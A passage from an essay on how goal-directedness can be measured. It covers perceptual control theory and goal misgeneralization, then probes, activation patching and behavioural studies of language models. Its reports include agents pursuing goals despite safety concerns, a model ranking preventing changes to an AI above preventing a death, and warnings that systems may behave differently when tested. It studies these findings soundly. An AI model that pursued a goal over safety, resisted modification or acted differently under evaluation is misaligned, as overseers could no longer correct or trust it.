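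A score describes a fit between a model and a system. The observer chooses the model but doesn't decide how well it fits. Two people who agree on the doors, the cheese and the formula will both calculate 0.37 for the mouse that goes right 90 per cent of the time, unless one of them makes a mistake.

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward through a train may move at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 metres per second relative to the track. Both speeds are matters of fact, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

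*Relational Observables and Physical Perspectivalism in General Relativity* (2024) distinguishes quantities whose values change with the frame from those that we only write differently in different frames. Measures of goal-directedness behave in both ways. MacDermott and colleagues prove that changing the units of a utility function does not change the score, so the score is the same whether the cheese is worth 1 or 100. Changing which outcomes a goal may concern can change the score completely, and nobody has a general rule for converting one score into the other. Abel and colleagues hold that all agency is relative to a frame, but they leave the mathematics of such frames to future work.

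Entropy is a closer comparison, partly because the two-door score is ln 2 minus the entropy of the mouse's choices. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) notes that entropy can depend on the observer, for instance when it measures the information that a black hole's horizon hides. In a more familiar example, a partition separates one mole each of two very similar gases, in equal compartments at room temperature, and is then removed. A chemist who can't tell the gases apart calculates that the entropy stays the same, while a colleague who can calculates that it rises by about 11.5 joules per kelvin. Both are correct for the variables they have chosen. But with suitable membranes the colleague could have extracted up to 3.5 kilojoules of work from the mixing, whereas mixing a gas with itself can't yield any work, whichever variables the observer chooses.

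The choice of goals and variables can have the same kind of consequences. Someone who models the mouse as wanting cheese can lure it into a trap by moving the cheese, if the model is right, while someone who models it as turning right out of habit will keep the trap on the right. Both models score equally well on a record where the cheese was always on the right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would still predict behaviour after circumstances change, which an experimenter can test by changing them.

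## Finding a goal by disturbing the system

One method for finding out what a person, animal or machine is trying to do relies on changing its circumstances. William Powers, an American physicist and engineer, developed the method after learning to repair control systems during the Second World War. In the 1950s he and two colleagues at a veterans' hospital in Chicago began to apply control theory from engineering to human behaviour, and their work grew into perceptual control theory. According to this theory, people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to reference values they set themselves.

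### What a control system controls

A car's cruise control keeps the speed at 65 miles an hour by giving the engine more fuel on a climb and less on a descent. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that a driver who uses it can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will burn, because fuel use varies with every hill and headwind. The device senses only the speed it keeps steady and cannot detect hills or wind.

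Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, generalized this into the principle that a control system controls its input, which is what it senses, and not its output, which is what it does. He thought that a diagram in Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) had hidden the principle from a generation of psychologists and biologists. In the diagram, an arrow labelled "input" enters from the left and meets a feedback arrow at a point where the system subtracts one from the other. The difference drives an "output", which leaves on the right.

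If we draw a thermostat this way, the arrow on the left is the dial. The sensor's reading arrives by the feedback path, though psychologists naturally took "input" to mean a stimulus, such as cold air reaching the sensor. The diagram also leaves out disturbances. Engineers draw the dial as an input because somebody will turn it. Animals have no such dial, so Powers concluded that their reference values come from inside them, and he regarded "purpose" as another name for these values. He wanted to relabel the output arrow "irrelevant side effects", since an effect that never gets back to the system's sensors matters only to onlookers.

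His example of a pilot shows why the labels matter. An experimenter asks the pilot to keep the artificial horizon on a mark, but the pilot holds it a little above the mark to lose height. The experimenter records an error, although the pilot is doing what he intends. If the experimenter persuades him to aim at the mark, the recorded error disappears, and so does the evidence that the pilot could have chosen another goal.

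Machines and animals differ less sharply than this suggests, because outside events can change an animal's reference values too. During an infection, the body's reference value for temperature rises. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* uses this to explain why people with a fever shiver and reach for blankets even though they are already warmer than usual.

### Dividing by 31

Suppose that a heater is keeping a room at 20 degrees, and that its output rises in proportion to any drop below that, unlike a thermostat that only switches a boiler on and off. Let d be the change in temperature that a disturbance would cause by itself, and e the error that remains once the heater has responded. The loop gain G is the correction that comes back round the loop for each degree of error, with a minus sign if it opposes the error. Then

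e = d + G × e, so e = d / (1 − G).

If the loop gain G is 0, the heater doesn't respond to an open window, and the room cools by the full 6.2 degrees. If G is −30, the error is −6.2 / 31, or −0.2 degrees, so the room settles at 19.8 degrees, with the heater making up the other 6. If somebody had wired the heater backwards, so that G was 0.5, the room would end up 12.4 degrees too cold. Powers estimated that practised people in his experiments had a loop gain of −30 or stronger.

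A heater that corrects by 30 times the error will overshoot, like the hand of the patient who spills his water, if it makes the whole correction at once and then waits for the result. It can still settle if at each step it moves its output only part of the way towards the full correction for the present error. With a loop gain of −30, moving 1/31 of the way brings the room to its final temperature in one step, and any fraction below 2/31 gets it there eventually.

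The same arithmetic is a reply to Glanville, who placed control between the switch and the room because each acts on the other. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, Powers (1989) argues that the two directions are not equal, and the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica repeats the argument. In our example, raising the setting by 1 degree warms the room by 30/31 of a degree, while weather that would otherwise warm it by 1 degree warms it by only 1/31. Both changes alter the heater's output by the same amount. The heater therefore keeps the temperature steady when the weather changes, but the weather does not keep the heater's output steady when the setting changes.

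### The test for the controlled variable

If a system controls a variable, disturbing that variable should have much less effect than physics alone would lead us to expect. Powers based a procedure on this, which comes to the following steps:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Do something that would disturb it.
3. Work out how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance.
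4. Measure how much it does change. If the change is about as large as predicted, the guess is wrong.
5. If the change is much smaller, check that the system's own action is opposing it, and that the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.
6. Revise the guess and try again.

The prediction in step 3 has to account for all the physics of the situation. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, and someone who had overlooked the bowl might think the marble was controlling its position. Once she allows for the slope, the marble moves as she would predict.

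Step 5 catches a different mistake. Some heating systems measure only the outdoor temperature and supply a fixed amount of heat for each reading. Such a system compensates for the weather and can keep a room at 20 degrees through a cold night, but it doesn't control the room's temperature, so it won't respond if someone opens a window.

When disturbances vary all the time, an experimenter can compare how much a variable fluctuates with how much it should have fluctuated. *Living Control Systems* gives the formula for a stability factor:

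S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance).

If a mark on a screen was expected to move with a standard deviation of 50 millimetres but moved with one of only 10, S is 1 − 50/10, or −4. A value near 0 means the variable moved about as much as expected, so nothing was controlling it. A positive value means the system's actions made the variable fluctuate more.

### One handle, four cursors

In the 1978 experiments, a practised participant moved a handle to raise and lower a cursor, a short bar of light on a screen. A computer added a slowly varying random amount to the cursor's position sixty times a second. The participant could detect this disturbance only through its effect on the cursor.

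Powers first asked participants to hold the cursor level with the middle row of a grid of dots. In a typical one-minute run, the cursor strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale, while the handle's movements almost perfectly mirrored the disturbance. When he asked for "some other position", participants chose a height and held the cursor there equally well. They could also keep it moving in a slow rhythm they chose. Once the disturbance began, the rhythm remained visible in the cursor, but the handle made large, irregular movements.

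In a later experiment, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four by the same amount, but the first and third went in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. Participants picked one cursor and held it steady while the others wandered. A controlled cursor typically had a stability factor between −4 and −9, meaning it fluctuated a fifth to a tenth as much as expected. For the uncontrolled cursors, the factor was between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Control ended when Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others had no effect.

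Powers then asked participants to hold something steady other than the position of a single cursor. This baffled most of them at first, and some needed broad hints. They could keep the first cursor level with the fourth while both drifted up and down together, or keep three cursors in a straight line or at a fixed angle. Including the positions of the four single cursors, he listed 16 quantities a person could control with the one handle, though only one at a time.

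This is good evidence for realism about purpose. The equipment allows all 16 possibilities, and every movement of the handle affects all of them, so neither the equipment nor the movement of the hand determines which one the participant is controlling. Yet an observer who guesses that the participant is controlling the third cursor when it is the second will get a factor near 0. A participant who is controlling the gap between the first cursor and the fourth will keep it steady whether or not an observer has thought to describe it that way, although Maturana could say that the description is the observer's.

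The experiments are weaker evidence of how common such goals are. Powers described them as demonstrations and reported typical results. He had also asked the participants to hold something steady, so he could be confident there was a controlled variable to find. An observer of a wild animal or an unfamiliar machine cannot assume there is one.

### The behavioural illusion

In the experiment with one cursor, the handle's correlation with the disturbance was usually stronger than 0.99, while its correlation with the cursor was usually below 0.1. A psychologist looking for the cause of the hand's movements would probably dismiss the cursor, although it was the only thing on the screen that could have guided them. She might conclude instead that the participant was responding to the disturbance, which the participant couldn't see.

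Powers thought this kind of mistake was widespread in experimental psychology, and he called it a behavioural illusion. An experimenter changes something, records how an animal responds, finds a regular relation between the two and takes it for a law about the animal. But if the animal is controlling a variable, the relation mostly reflects how its actions affect that variable.

Suppose one centimetre of handle movement moves the cursor one centimetre. The hand must then move four centimetres to cancel a four-centimetre disturbance. If the experimenter changes the link so that the cursor moves two centimetres for each centimetre of handle movement, the hand will move only two centimetres. The apparent law relating the disturbance to the hand's movement has changed, although nothing about the participant has. Powers tried this with a curved relation, making the handle a third as effective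 at the centre of the screen as at the edges. The handle's movements then followed the curve he had calculated from the link, and most participants noticed nothing.

His example from nature is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns its head to follow a bug. The head follows the bug very accurately. This accuracy comes from geometry, because any bird that corrects small movements of the image on its retina strongly enough will turn its head by the same angle as the bug moves. It doesn't come from an equally accurate mechanism that converts each position of the bug into a position of the head. If the bird tracked the bug perfectly, the image would stay still and such a mechanism would have nothing to respond to.

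Powers applied the same reasoning to rats that press a lever for food. If a rat works to get 10 pellets an hour, it has to press 50 times an hour when each pellet takes five presses and 100 times when each takes ten. If the experimenter also gives it 4 free pellets an hour, the rat needs to earn only 6, so at ten presses per pellet it should press 60 times. It should stop when the free food reaches 10 pellets an hour, so the experimenter can measure the reference value this way. According to Powers, rats do press faster when each pellet takes more presses, and less as free food increases. Someone who recorded only the presses might think the rat wanted food more when each pellet took more presses.

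To infer a goal from a record of actions, an observer also needs to know what the actions keep the same, because the actions themselves vary with the circumstances.

### Boxing kangaroos

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can identify a goal just by watching. They showed viewers a 32-second video of two people moving pens on a whiteboard, with a rubber band joining the pens. The band had a knot in the middle, and the person on the right had told the person on the left to keep the knot over a dot. Viewers had to guess the instruction.

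None of the 102 viewers in the first study got it right. One wrong answer was that the person on the left was drawing two kangaroos boxing. In a second study, 13 per cent of the 203 people who were new to the demonstration answered correctly. Telling people where to look didn't help. In a third study, 5 of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot gave the right answer, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the pen.

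The knot stays over the dot only if the two pens make roughly equal and opposite movements, so the person on the right was largely determining what the person on the left drew. A viewer could find this out with her own rubber band. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a version in which one person pulls on the band while another keeps the knot over a coin. The second person does this just as well when a large book hides the first person's hand and leaves only the knot and the coin visible, even though the second person seems to be copying that hand in mirror image.

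The viewers' mistakes are weaker evidence for realism than they seem. Willett and colleagues assume that behaviour has a correct goal, and in the video that goal came from an instruction. Someone who thinks that purposes exist only in descriptions can accept that the viewers failed to guess an instruction. The book's example is better evidence, because anyone can see that the knot stays in place, even without knowing what the second person has agreed to do.

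To show that the drawing was a side effect, Willett and colleagues also built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot over the dot. A model like this can show that we don't need a second goal to explain the movements, but not that the person had no other goal, such as helping a colleague.

### Variables that move together

The observer has to think of the right variable before she can test it. Powers could list 16 candidates because he had designed the display. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a computer program by the psychologist Richard Marken that has a similar advantage. Several numbers drift around a screen, and the user's mouse pushes all of them in the same way. The user secretly chooses one number to control, and may even write a name with it. The program identifies that number because its movements correlate least with the mouse's. But the program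 can choose only among the numbers on the screen, so it would be wrong if the user were controlling the distance between two of them.

The test also can't distinguish between variables that always change together. In a demonstration from Marken's *Just Following Instructions*, a person adjusts the size of one disk while another disk provides the context. As long as the context stays constant, the person seems to be controlling the disk's size. When the context varies, the person turns out to be controlling the relation between the two disks. Marken concludes that instructors shouldn't assume people are controlling what they were asked to control.

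Some possible goals are harder to tell apart. Suppose a person has to keep a cursor level with a moving target beside it. She may be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line that joins them. A vertical gap of 1 centimetre makes an angle of about 11 degrees if they are 5 centimetres apart sideways, but about 3 degrees if they are 20 centimetres apart. Someone who controls the angle should therefore allow larger gaps when the two are far apart. But so might someone who controls the distance and finds it harder to judge across a wide space. To tell which she is controlling, an experimenter needs a model of each possibility that predicts how the gaps will change with the sideways distance, not just that they will grow.

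No disturbance can distinguish an agent that likes tea from one that likes coffee but always acts against that preference. On Powers's view, both agents have the same purpose, because he identifies a purpose with the state a system maintains.

### Goals that are not steady states

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* also applies the test to a Mr Smith walking down the street. If we suspect he wants exercise, we can offer him a lift. If we think he wants a newspaper, we can tell him that the shop has sold out but a machine in the other direction still has some, and see whether he turns round.

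This is a sensible way to find out, but it is much less precise than the earlier tests. Mr Smith may refuse the lift because he doesn't get into cars with strangers. Unlike with the room and the cursor, we have no predicted amount of change to compare with the result, and we can't repeat the experiment once he has bought his newspaper. The test works best on variables that a system controls continuously. It still works when the reference value moves, as with the participants' rhythms, but it tells us much less about aims such as winning an election or finishing a book.

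Powers dealt with larger aims by proposing a hierarchy in which higher control systems set the reference values of lower ones. For example, Mr Smith walks to the shop to get a newspaper, wants the newspaper to check share prices, and checks them because he hopes to retire at sixty. An observer moves up the hierarchy by asking why he does something and down it by asking how. The observer could in principle test for a controlled variable at every level, but more actions can serve a higher goal, so it is harder to predict what any one disturbance would do.

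A system can also pursue a goal unsuccessfully. For the patient with a damaged cerebellum, the distance between the glass and his mouth would have a positive stability factor, so the test would fail to detect his goal of drinking.

Even a strongly negative factor shows only that the system holds a variable near a certain value, not that anything inside the system represents that value. Powers's equations include no assumptions about the system's internal organization, and he said that we observe a living thing's reference signals only indirectly, as the states it prefers.

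Powers was nevertheless a firm realist about purpose. In a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, he called purpose an inherent aspect of any control system and attributed it to the enzymes that repair DNA. By that standard, a thermostat has a purpose too, although its owner sets the target temperature.

### Critics, later experiments and artificial agents

In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) asked 16 students to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in an animated display, using the same output each time. As with the four cursors, someone who watched only the students' actions could not have told which of the three they were controlling. Marken's later guide to such research, *The Study of Living Control Systems*, is for psychologists who want to study the purposes of behaviour rather than its causes.

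Much of the evidence comes from researchers who already accept the theory. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) provides an outside comparison. It quotes Parr and colleagues on how the theory differs from active inference, which holds that people act to make their predictions about their own sensations come true. In both theories a perceptual prediction or reference guides action, but only active inference includes acting in anticipation. Powers granted that anticipation might occasionally help but denied that it could replace feedback, since most disturbances are unpredictable. He may have underrated anticipation, because a good driver speeds up before the hill. This objection applies more to the theory than to the test, which would still show that the driver was controlling her speed.

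*PCT and Beyond* (2016), which is sympathetic to the theory, observes that robotics already uses negative feedback everywhere, though its engineers usually focus on producing a required output with a single loop. Powers said that control engineers were familiar with what he called the behavioural illusion. His ideas were therefore a much bigger challenge to psychologists than to engineers.

Some researchers have used the theory to build artificial agents. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control* (2021) describes one controller that played two Atari games without any training and matched or beat the published results of systems that had learned to play. This shows that a system can play well by controlling what it senses, but the designers had chosen its goals, so nobody had to discover them.

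Marken's program *Find Mind* comes closer to testing an artificial agent. Numbers again drift around a screen, but this time one of them is a control system with a changing reference position. They all look alike until the user tries to push each one into a box in the middle. Only the control system resists, and *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* remarks that it feels quite alive. By pushing the numbers, the user can find out which one has a goal without reading the code.

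The test would be harder to apply to an agent that has learned to play a paddle game, because nobody programmed a reference position into it. An experimenter could shift the paddle or the ball mid-game and measure how much of the gap between them the agent removed. By Powers's standard, though, the agent could be controlling its score only if it could sense the score. Even if its developers used the score as the reward throughout training, the finished agent might be controlling only the gap between the paddle and the ball.

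## Behavioural experiments on language models

In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward, but an agent whose goal was the coin would have done as well in training as one whose goal was the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent usually ran to the end of the level instead of going to the coin.

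The agent still picked up coins on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, so the trained agent probably wasn't aiming for it. The result doesn't show what the trained agent's goal was. It might have been heading for the wall, or just have had a habit of moving right. Finding out would take another experiment, perhaps with the wall on the left.

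More varied training can prevent the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to pursue coins wherever they were.

The agent's history suggests a different purpose than its behaviour does. Training kept the habit of running right because it led to coins, so on Larry Wright's account the habit's function is to get coins. An agent that runs past a coin is then failing at that function, like the bacterium that swims towards a sugar that doesn't feed it.

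### Why language models are harder to test

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model can be told what goal to pursue. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon and the model looks for cheap flights, the request alone can explain its behaviour. The model may also be playing a character, such as a travel agent who looks for bargains. If it books an expensive flight, it may have misread the page rather than lacked the goal of saving money.

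*Just Do It!?* (2025) illustrates the last problem. It tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where they should have put safety or feasibility before their assigned goal. On average, they showed an intention to pursue the goal anyway in 80.8 per cent of cases. Two small models completed only about a fifth of these tasks, which made them look safer, but the study attributes this to their limited ability.

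Some definitions add to the confusion between pursuing a goal and being able to achieve it. *Defining AI Agents* describes goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. By that standard, a patient who spills his water whenever he tries to drink is less goal-directed than someone with a steady hand, although he may be trying harder. Arghal and colleagues likewise warn that a model may keep failing because it lacks the ability.

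### Does a model use the abilities it has?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by measuring a model's abilities first and then asking how fully it used them. Their formula is

score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A model scores 0 if it acts at random and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly.

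In one task, the model was given up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. To find out how well the model could measure, the experimenters separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size as the model's and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

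Suppose that a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers average 17.2 and the model's average 16.1. The model gains 1.1 centimetres over random choice and the simulated builder gains 2.2, so the model scores 0.5. Another model that built the same towers would score 1 if it measured so badly that its simulated builder averaged only 16.1.

The other tasks were harder. In the second, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also had to build them, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all this with measuring the blocks.

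Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum, and most of the others scored clearly below it on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it went ahead without doing so, and its towers were not the best possible.

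Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when urged to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its abilities allowed.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may train models to keep their answers short, and a model whose goal is to finish quickly has a reason not to measure a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they tested only the goal in the prompt. Their method also assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. If a model is careless on those too, the method will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score.

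All eight models are long out of date, and apparently nobody has published a rerun on newer ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The ranking is of wider interest because it was roughly the same on all four tasks. The models all received the goal of building a tall tower from the same instructions, so the differences in how fully they pursued it must have come from the models themselves.

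### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

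Their method treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose that tea, coffee and juice have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose tea over coffee 84 per cent of the time, coffee over juice 84 per cent, and tea over juice 98 per cent. Since the first two figures largely determine the third, the choices could turn out not to fit.

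In experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, the larger the model, the better its choices fitted a utility function. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were made by tossing a coin. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

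Some of the preferences were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

### Does the method create the preferences?

The models had to answer A or B, even if they had no preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A regardless of which option was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, pointing out that the model consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Their interpretation is reasonable, and averaging over both orders also made the utility functions fit better.

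Other researchers let models say that they have no preference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they preferred both options equally or that it depended. Each model gave one of these answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of questions about its stated preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not replicate once a model could choose indifference.

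Forcing a choice can make a model look more decided than it is. It can also reveal a real but slight leaning, just as a guest who says she doesn't mind what she drinks may still take tea nine times out of ten. But a slight leaning is not enough to show that a model holds a strong moral view.

Khan and colleagues also tested how survey format affects models' answers by reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words. The resulting shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people.

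A further objection is that a model may not have a single set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models chose inconsistently even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. It also found that a single ranking plus random noise could not explain these choices, and that several rankings predicted them better.

Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; and juice, tea, coffee. It will choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each two thirds of the time. No single utility function produces that cycle, although each ranking is consistent.

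### Asking the same question in a different task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In one experiment, the models compared countries, for instance by which had the better "vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10 per cent, and changing how randomly the model picks its words did so in 5 per cent.

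They then fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes. The overall rankings hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The ratio between the utilities of two outcomes typically differed between tasks by a factor of about two and a half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it had no task.

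These results count against quoting a single exchange rate between American and Japanese lives as a fact about a model. They don't show that the model's preferences changed. A student may choose one example for an essay and another for Reddit because she expects different readers, without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models changed their preferences or only their guesses about what the user wanted.

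### Working for a preferred outcome

As mentioned in the discussion of Dennett, language models don't seem to do better work for outcomes that they say they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) supports this with an experiment on seven models. The utilities fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote pieces for a competition whose sponsor would pay for one of the outcomes if the piece won.

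Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But they did worse work when offered a harmful outcome than when offered none. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so this may be a trained reaction rather than a sign that models weigh outcomes in general.

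*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games. It used models' answers to questions to predict what the models would do in the final round, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with.

Utility functions fitted to answers therefore predict other answers of the same kind very well, and actions much less well.

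### Using a score in a rule

Regulators may need to decide how closely to supervise an AI system before anyone agrees on whether it wants anything. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) designed the Functional Intentionality Test for this situation in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five parts, including volition (starting actions without being told), and average the scores. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 start at averages of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6.

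One example is an imaginary system that drafts contracts for a lawyer and revises them on its own initiative. Its estimated score of 3.0 puts it at level 3, so the lawyer might have to approve important clauses, and the developer might have to limit what the system remembers between drafts.

The average score can be a poor guide to how much supervision a system needs. A system with 4 points each for purpose, volition and commitment, 2 for coherence and none for foresight averages 2.8, which puts it at level 2. A system with 3 points for everything is at level 3. Yet the first may need closer supervision, because it persistently pursues its goals without foreseeing the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest adjusting safeguards to the separate scores, which seems wiser than relying on the level.

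A rule can use a quantity that depends on an observer's choices as long as the rule fixes those choices. Noise limits usually give more weight to the pitches that people hear best. A rule written for dogs would use different weights, but under either rule a factory exceeds the limit or doesn't. Similarly, a rule about AI systems could specify the tasks, the scoring and what counts as one system. Without a definition of one system, a company could divide an agent into two programs that each score low but pursue a goal together.

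Even if everyone calculates a score in the same way, it is useful only if it predicts something worth regulating. Nobody has yet shown that systems at level 3 cause more harm, or harm that is harder to trace, than systems at level 1. Chiappetta and Mahari call their test a proposal that still needs validating, and warn that systems might behave differently when tested. They treat a high score as a reason to supervise the system more closely, not as proof of a guilty mind, and they keep legal responsibility with people.

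### The model, the prompt or the character?

The Functional Intentionality Test scores a whole system, including its memory and tools, so a regulator doesn't have to decide which part of the system has the goal. But an engineer who wants to remove a goal needs to know where it comes from. If it comes from the prompt, new instructions should remove it. If it belongs to a character the model is playing, it should persist under new instructions but disappear when the model plays someone else. If it persists through both changes, there is more reason to attribute it to the model itself, and removing it will probably take more training.

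How fully a model used its abilities in the block tasks seems to be a trait of the model, though nobody has tested whether it persists when the model plays a different character. It is less clear whether the preferences in Mazeika and colleagues' study belong to the model. In a side experiment, they told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its choices. The correlation between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while that between Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. The same network produced all of them, so a utility function that fits a model's choices doesn't show that the preferences are the model's. They may belong to the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play.

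It is hard to tell from a language model's behaviour whether it has a goal or is playing a character who has that goal. Someone who sees an actor hoard gold as a miser can't tell from the play alone whether he wants gold or wants to play a man who wants gold, but she could find out by offering him some after the play. A language model has no clear equivalent of being offstage. When Trhlik and colleagues gave their models no writing task, the models still reasoned in a formal style, much as they did for a school essay, so having no task was another context for them to respond to.

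## Looking for goals inside neural networks

Researchers can examine a language model's internal calculations when its behaviour doesn't show whether it has a goal or is only playing a character who has one. A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record these numbers and change them mid-calculation to see what happens. But the activations come without labels, so researchers have to work out what they stand for.

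### Reading activations and replacing them

A probe is a small model that learns to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose that a game-playing network has just two activations at some layer, and we want to know whether it is about to move left or right. We record the activations over thousands of moves, note what the network did next each time, and fit a pair of weights to each answer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, then computes

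score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂

for each answer, where g₁ and g₂ are the activations and w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and picks the answer with the higher score. If the weights are 1 and −1 for "left" and −1 and 1 for "right", activations of 0.2 and 0.5 score −0.3 for left and 0.3 for right, so the probe answers "right".

If the probe is usually correct, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, an engineer could infer what a thermostat has just detected from the temperature of the boiler's flue pipe, because the pipe is hot when the room has been cold. But the thermostat doesn't respond to the pipe's temperature. The engineer can test this by heating the pipe, which doesn't affect the boiler, and then warming the thermostat's metal strip, which turns the boiler off.

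Activation patching is the equivalent test for a network. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. A related method adds a probe's weights to the activations. In the example above, adding the weights for "left" changes the activations to 1.2 and −0.5, which the probe classifies as "left" with a score of 1.7. If the network now moves left, the probe has found something the network uses.

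Probing and patching can both mislead. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, as a chess program can find a good move from a photograph of the board although the photograph contains no plan. Patching one place may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues combined both methods with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that anyone can download from OpenAI. They instructed the model to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. At each step it received the grid written out in symbols and had to answer up, down, left or right. The 300 grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from empty rooms to dense mazes, and the model attempted each one ten times.

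In empty rooms the model always chose one of the best moves, and in the densest mazes it did so 66.6 per cent of the time. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. The model's behaviour therefore can't be explained by a habit of moving in one direction, which may explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were mistakes, but three quarters of those mistakes took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal four percentage points less often than on matching grids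 without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs, that gap could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training data. The instructions may also have contributed, since they included a long explanation of how keys open doors. It is also unclear whether getting the key was a goal or just a distraction. An experimenter could test this by placing the key farther and farther from the best route and measuring how long a detour the model will make for it.

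### The map inside the model

To see how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on activations from a middle layer, recorded at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the grid. They could then draw a map by applying the probe to every square.

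The probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares. On grids where the more powerful probe reached 75.7 per cent, a linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent, so the information isn't simple to read.

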